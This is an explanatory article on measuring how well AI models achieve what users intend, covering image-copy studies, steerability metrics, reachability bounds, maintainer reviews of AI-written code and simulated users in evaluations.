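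277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures. Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the copies and very satisfied with 10%. Practice helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the original than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of that improvement was probably luck. The researchers had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any results. With as many attempts as the participants had, the model's best rewrite achieved 52% of the improvement that participants achieved with their best attempt, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%.

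Vafa and colleagues also asked raters whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture the model had made from it. Raters chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. In those cases, the user seems to have described the goal reasonably well and the model didn't follow the description. But if both pictures fit a vague prompt equally well, raters forced to choose would split about evenly, so the 54% is weak evidence that the models were at fault.

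In a smaller study, people saw a news headline and a version of it rewritten in a different style. They had to get a language model to produce the rewritten version without using any of its words in the prompt. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, which did not clearly improve between the first attempt and the last.

These goals are much more specific than most people's. Someone who wants clip art for a presentation would accept many different pictures, so the 60% probably overstates how often image models disappoint ordinary users. The ban on using the target's words also makes the headline task somewhat artificial. The score can easily be raised without making the model more useful, because a model that could draw only one picture would score perfectly. When Vafa and colleagues restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 to fewer random starting points, people's copies got closer to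 the goals, but the model could no longer come as close to pictures from other models.

### Misses and side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured both the size and the direction of a model's error when it rewrites text. Programs score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These scores are the text's coordinates, and the goal is a point in the same space. The direction of the error shows what went wrong, which a rating of how close a copy came doesn't show.

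Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$, which splits into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested change}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

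Miscalibration means changing the text too much or too little in the requested direction. Orthogonality measures side effects, which are changes the user didn't ask for.

For example, suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The table shows the scores for three possible rewrites.

| Rewrite (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
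|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, but also more formal (0.6, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Much too hard (0.9, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unchanged copy (0.3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the error is 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the total error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. The requested change was 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, a total distance of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, and 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. The last row shows that orthogonality is not useful alone, because a model can avoid all side effects by doing nothing.

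Chang and colleagues tested models on 64 texts with 32 goals each. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, in prompts such as "make this slightly more formal". Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, hardly improved with size. The best median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, so even that model's typical rewrite was about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

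When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for a text that was harder to read, the text usually became more formal as a side effect. The model's steering error was 0.404 when they asked for difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for opposite changes, such as harder to read but less formal. Harder texts tend to be more formal, so the model may have learned to treat difficulty and formality as one thing.

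The test counts a more formal text as an error if the user only asked for a harder one. This assumes that users want everything they didn't mention to stay the same, but a teacher who asks for a harder text may expect longer words and a more formal tone. Ambiguity can't explain all the side effects, however, because they remained severe when the prompt said not to change anything else.

The models can produce better answers than they typically do. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four versions and the researchers kept the one closest to the goal, the median error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Choosing the closest version required knowing the goal's coordinates, which a real user couldn't supply.

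Training on the steering error helped too, in a simpler version of the task with only difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model had copied the original in 13% of cases, which kept its side effects low, and the trained model no longer copied it. When the reward covered only side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than copying the text every time.

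### What a user can reach

Both tests start from particular goals. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the whole range of outputs that a user can get, using two ideas from control theory. The reachable set contains every value of a measured property, such as formality, that the user can get from a given start to the conversation. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from all starts or, in practice, from a large share of them, such as 90%.

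Nobody can try every prompt, so GenCtrl samples prompts at random and records the results. Suppose it divides formality into $N$ bands, and a random prompt lands in a certain band with probability $p$. The chance that $m$ prompts all miss that band is $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bands is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

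With ten bands, $p$ = 5% and $\delta$ = 5%, this gives 104 prompts. The theorem also requires at least as many prompts as bands. If a band is still empty after these prompts, it will almost certainly be hard to reach for a user who prompts in the same way. The calculation uses no information about the model, so it works for any system, including one that researchers can access only through a website.

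Estimating the controllable set takes far more samples, because GenCtrl must repeat the procedure from many starting points and keep only the values reached from all of them. By the paper's second theorem, testing whether values are reachable from 90% of starts, with an error of at most 5%, takes 57 starting points. Each of the 57 estimates must also be much more reliable than before, since any of them could be wrong. With 180 conversations per start, about 10,000 in all, the overall confidence is roughly 90%.

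Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. After each story, the user's next message gave the story's actual formality and the requested one. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma3 4B were fully controllable within five turns, but SmolLM3 3B was not.

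A model can be fully controllable in this sense and still not do what users ask. If it wrote formal stories when asked for informal ones and vice versa, every level of formality would be reachable, but only for a user who knew to ask for the opposite. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how far the output was from the request. For Qwen3 14B without examples, the average error was about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 that random formality levels would give. Among image models asked to draw between 0 and 20 objects, the best, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5. Placing an object in a given part of the picture was even harder.

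The guarantee applies only to the chosen prompts, starting points and scoring program. The researchers checked by hand that some prompt did reach the requested levels of formality, so the failures came from their prompt templates and not from absolute limits of the models. A skilled user might do much better. The scoring program can also be wrong. In the counting test it was an object detector, which has the same weaknesses here as in other image tests.

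### Asking the maintainers

In all these tests, researchers give people or models a goal that nobody really has. Open-source software is a more natural case, because a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and have standards that a bug report doesn't mention.

*Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with a full review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found that a maintainer could not have accepted any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers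 had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task.

The reviewers did not maintain these projects, so they were still guessing at someone else's standards. METR (2026) therefore recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before.

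The maintainers accepted 68% of those human-written changes. METR treats this as the best score one can expect and divides the models' scores by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

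The 68% figure casts some doubt on the idea that the person with the intention is the best judge. Some of these rejections may be due to the artificial setting, in which maintainers read old changes without their usual automatic checks. But maintainers also disagree with one another, and a project's standards change. With 47 changes, the figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a raw score of 34% could correspond to anything from 42% to 62% after the adjustment. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

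The models had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

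In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write down their standards, because having them review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task has hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

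Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter rubrics. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted sum of the rubric items. The new version separates the models much more clearly:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
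| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its solutions that maintainers would accept can differ from this score, which also depends on how many points each solution earned. About 61% of solutions would have passed the blocking criteria if each of those earned 80% of the points, compared with 49.1% if each earned full points.

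A rubric written in advance also can't include an objection that the maintainer would think of only after reading the code. For example, a model might solve the problem by adding a large dependency that the rubric doesn't cover. METR's maintainers could reject such a change because they read it. FrontierCode gives up some of that flexibility so that it can grade new models by the same criteria.

### Letting the model ask

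Cognition says people still have to step in when agents write code partly because agents have trouble inferring what users want and respecting constraints users haven't stated. A model that is unsure can also ask. The tenant's request for a letter to the landlord doesn't specify how firm the letter should be, and the model could find out with one question.

Questions cost the user time, so asking isn't always right. Suppose the model's best guess is correct with probability $q$, a wrong guess costs the user $L$ minutes, and answering a question costs $c$ minutes. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

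$$(1 - q)\,L > c.$$

Suppose a letter in the wrong tone wastes five minutes of the tenant's time, and answering a question takes half a minute. If the model gives one tone a 70% probability of being right, guessing that tone wastes 1.5 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the probability is 95%, guessing wastes only 0.25 minutes on average, so the question would be a nuisance because it takes longer to answer.

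A test that scores only whether the final output is right would reward a model for asking about everything. Evaluators therefore have to deduct points for each question and include complete requests, where the model should ask nothing. The right penalty depends on the user. Someone about to let an agent work for three hours will hardly mind spending half a minute answering a question, unless it comes after they have left their desk.

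Vafa and colleagues tested a system in which users choose between pictures instead of answering questions in words. After the first prompt, participants saw two variations of the generated picture and either picked one or kept the original, then repeated this with the picture they had chosen. In one version, the variations were random. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how different the variations should be, depending on the round and on whether the user had just rejected the previous suggestions. Five hundred people took part, and every method had a limit of five attempts. The table gives the share of cases in which the last picture was closer to the goal than the first.

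| | Ordinary pictures | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing between random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing between learned variations | 74.2% | 70.7% |

Choosing worked better than rewriting even though participants couldn't change their prompt after the first round. Each round was also quick, with a wait of about five seconds and no typing. The method may help because people can recognise what they want more easily than describe it, particularly with abstract patterns.

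The advantage of the learned variations is a little less certain because the researchers used DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two pictures look to people, both as the reward in training and to measure closeness. The random variations had no such training and still beat rewriting. All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model, so the gain could be different for image models that follow prompts better.

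A model also has to be able to use the answer to a clarifying question. In GenCtrl's formality test, the user told the models the exact size of their error after every story, which is more precise feedback than most people could give. The models still often overshot in the other direction, so a clarifying question would not have helped them.

### Simulated users who follow the script too well

To test how well a model asks questions, researchers need someone to answer them. Real people are expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, based on a description of who the user is and what they want. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with real ones.

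Researchers took real conversations with chatbots and had Gemini 3.1 Pro describe each user, including how familiar the person seemed with AI systems. Another model then played a user with that description. A judge scored how well the simulated user and the real user each matched the description.

The simulated users scored 0.90 and the real people 0.72, even though the descriptions were of those same people. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the scores were 0.86 and 0.58, so the result isn't just Gemini favouring its own kind of text. Real people don't act in character all the time. Someone who knows a lot about computers may still type a lazy question, while the simulated version sounds like an expert in every message. (With a different kind of description, a summary of how the conversation went, the real people scored higher, at 0.92 against 0.85.)

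If a simulator is meant to imitate people, the best adherence score is the human one, and a simulator can score too high or too low. A simulator that Tennenholtz and colleagues trained on real conversations scored 0.56 on the same traits, 0.16 below the human score. The prompted simulator scored 0.18 above the human score, so by this measure the two were about equally far off. An ordinary leaderboard, which ranks higher scores first, would have put the prompted simulator far ahead.

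The simulated users also behaved differently in ways that matter for clarifying questions:

| | Real people | Prompted simulator | Simulator with a changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 4.3 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Refine the request step by step | 48.4% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Give highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 28.4% | 21.1% |

More detail in a request leaves less to ask about, so a test with the prompted simulator would probably undervalue a model that asks good questions. The test may also make questions look easier to answer than they are, because the simulator can consult a description of the user, while a real person may not know the answer.

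The last column is for a simulator that writes down the user's current mood and immediate aim before each message, based only on the conversation so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it resolves the distortions. That is fair for conversation length, but its simulated users still refine their requests much less often than people do.

A description of a simulated user can reveal the outcome that the test is meant to measure. Suppose an old shopping assistant recommends two products equally often, and customers buy one 80% of the time it is recommended and the other 20%. Half of the recorded customers buy something. If researchers label each customer "buys" or "doesn't buy" and simulate both kinds in the recorded proportions, half of the simulated customers will buy something no matter what the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always recommends the more popular product should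 succeed 80% of the time, but the simulation will still give 50%. Researchers who fix a user's intention in advance therefore have to base it only on what was true before the conversation began.

Nearly half of the real conversations involved step-by-step refinement, but that label covers both people who are correcting the model and people who are changing their minds. For the second group, there may be little to fix. Someone who asks for a logo with a fox, sees it and decides that an owl would be better did not want an owl at the start. In Vafa and colleagues' picture test, a participant who did this would have failed to reproduce the fox. To tell these groups apart, researchers could ask users after each revision whether the model had misunderstood them or had given them a new idea.
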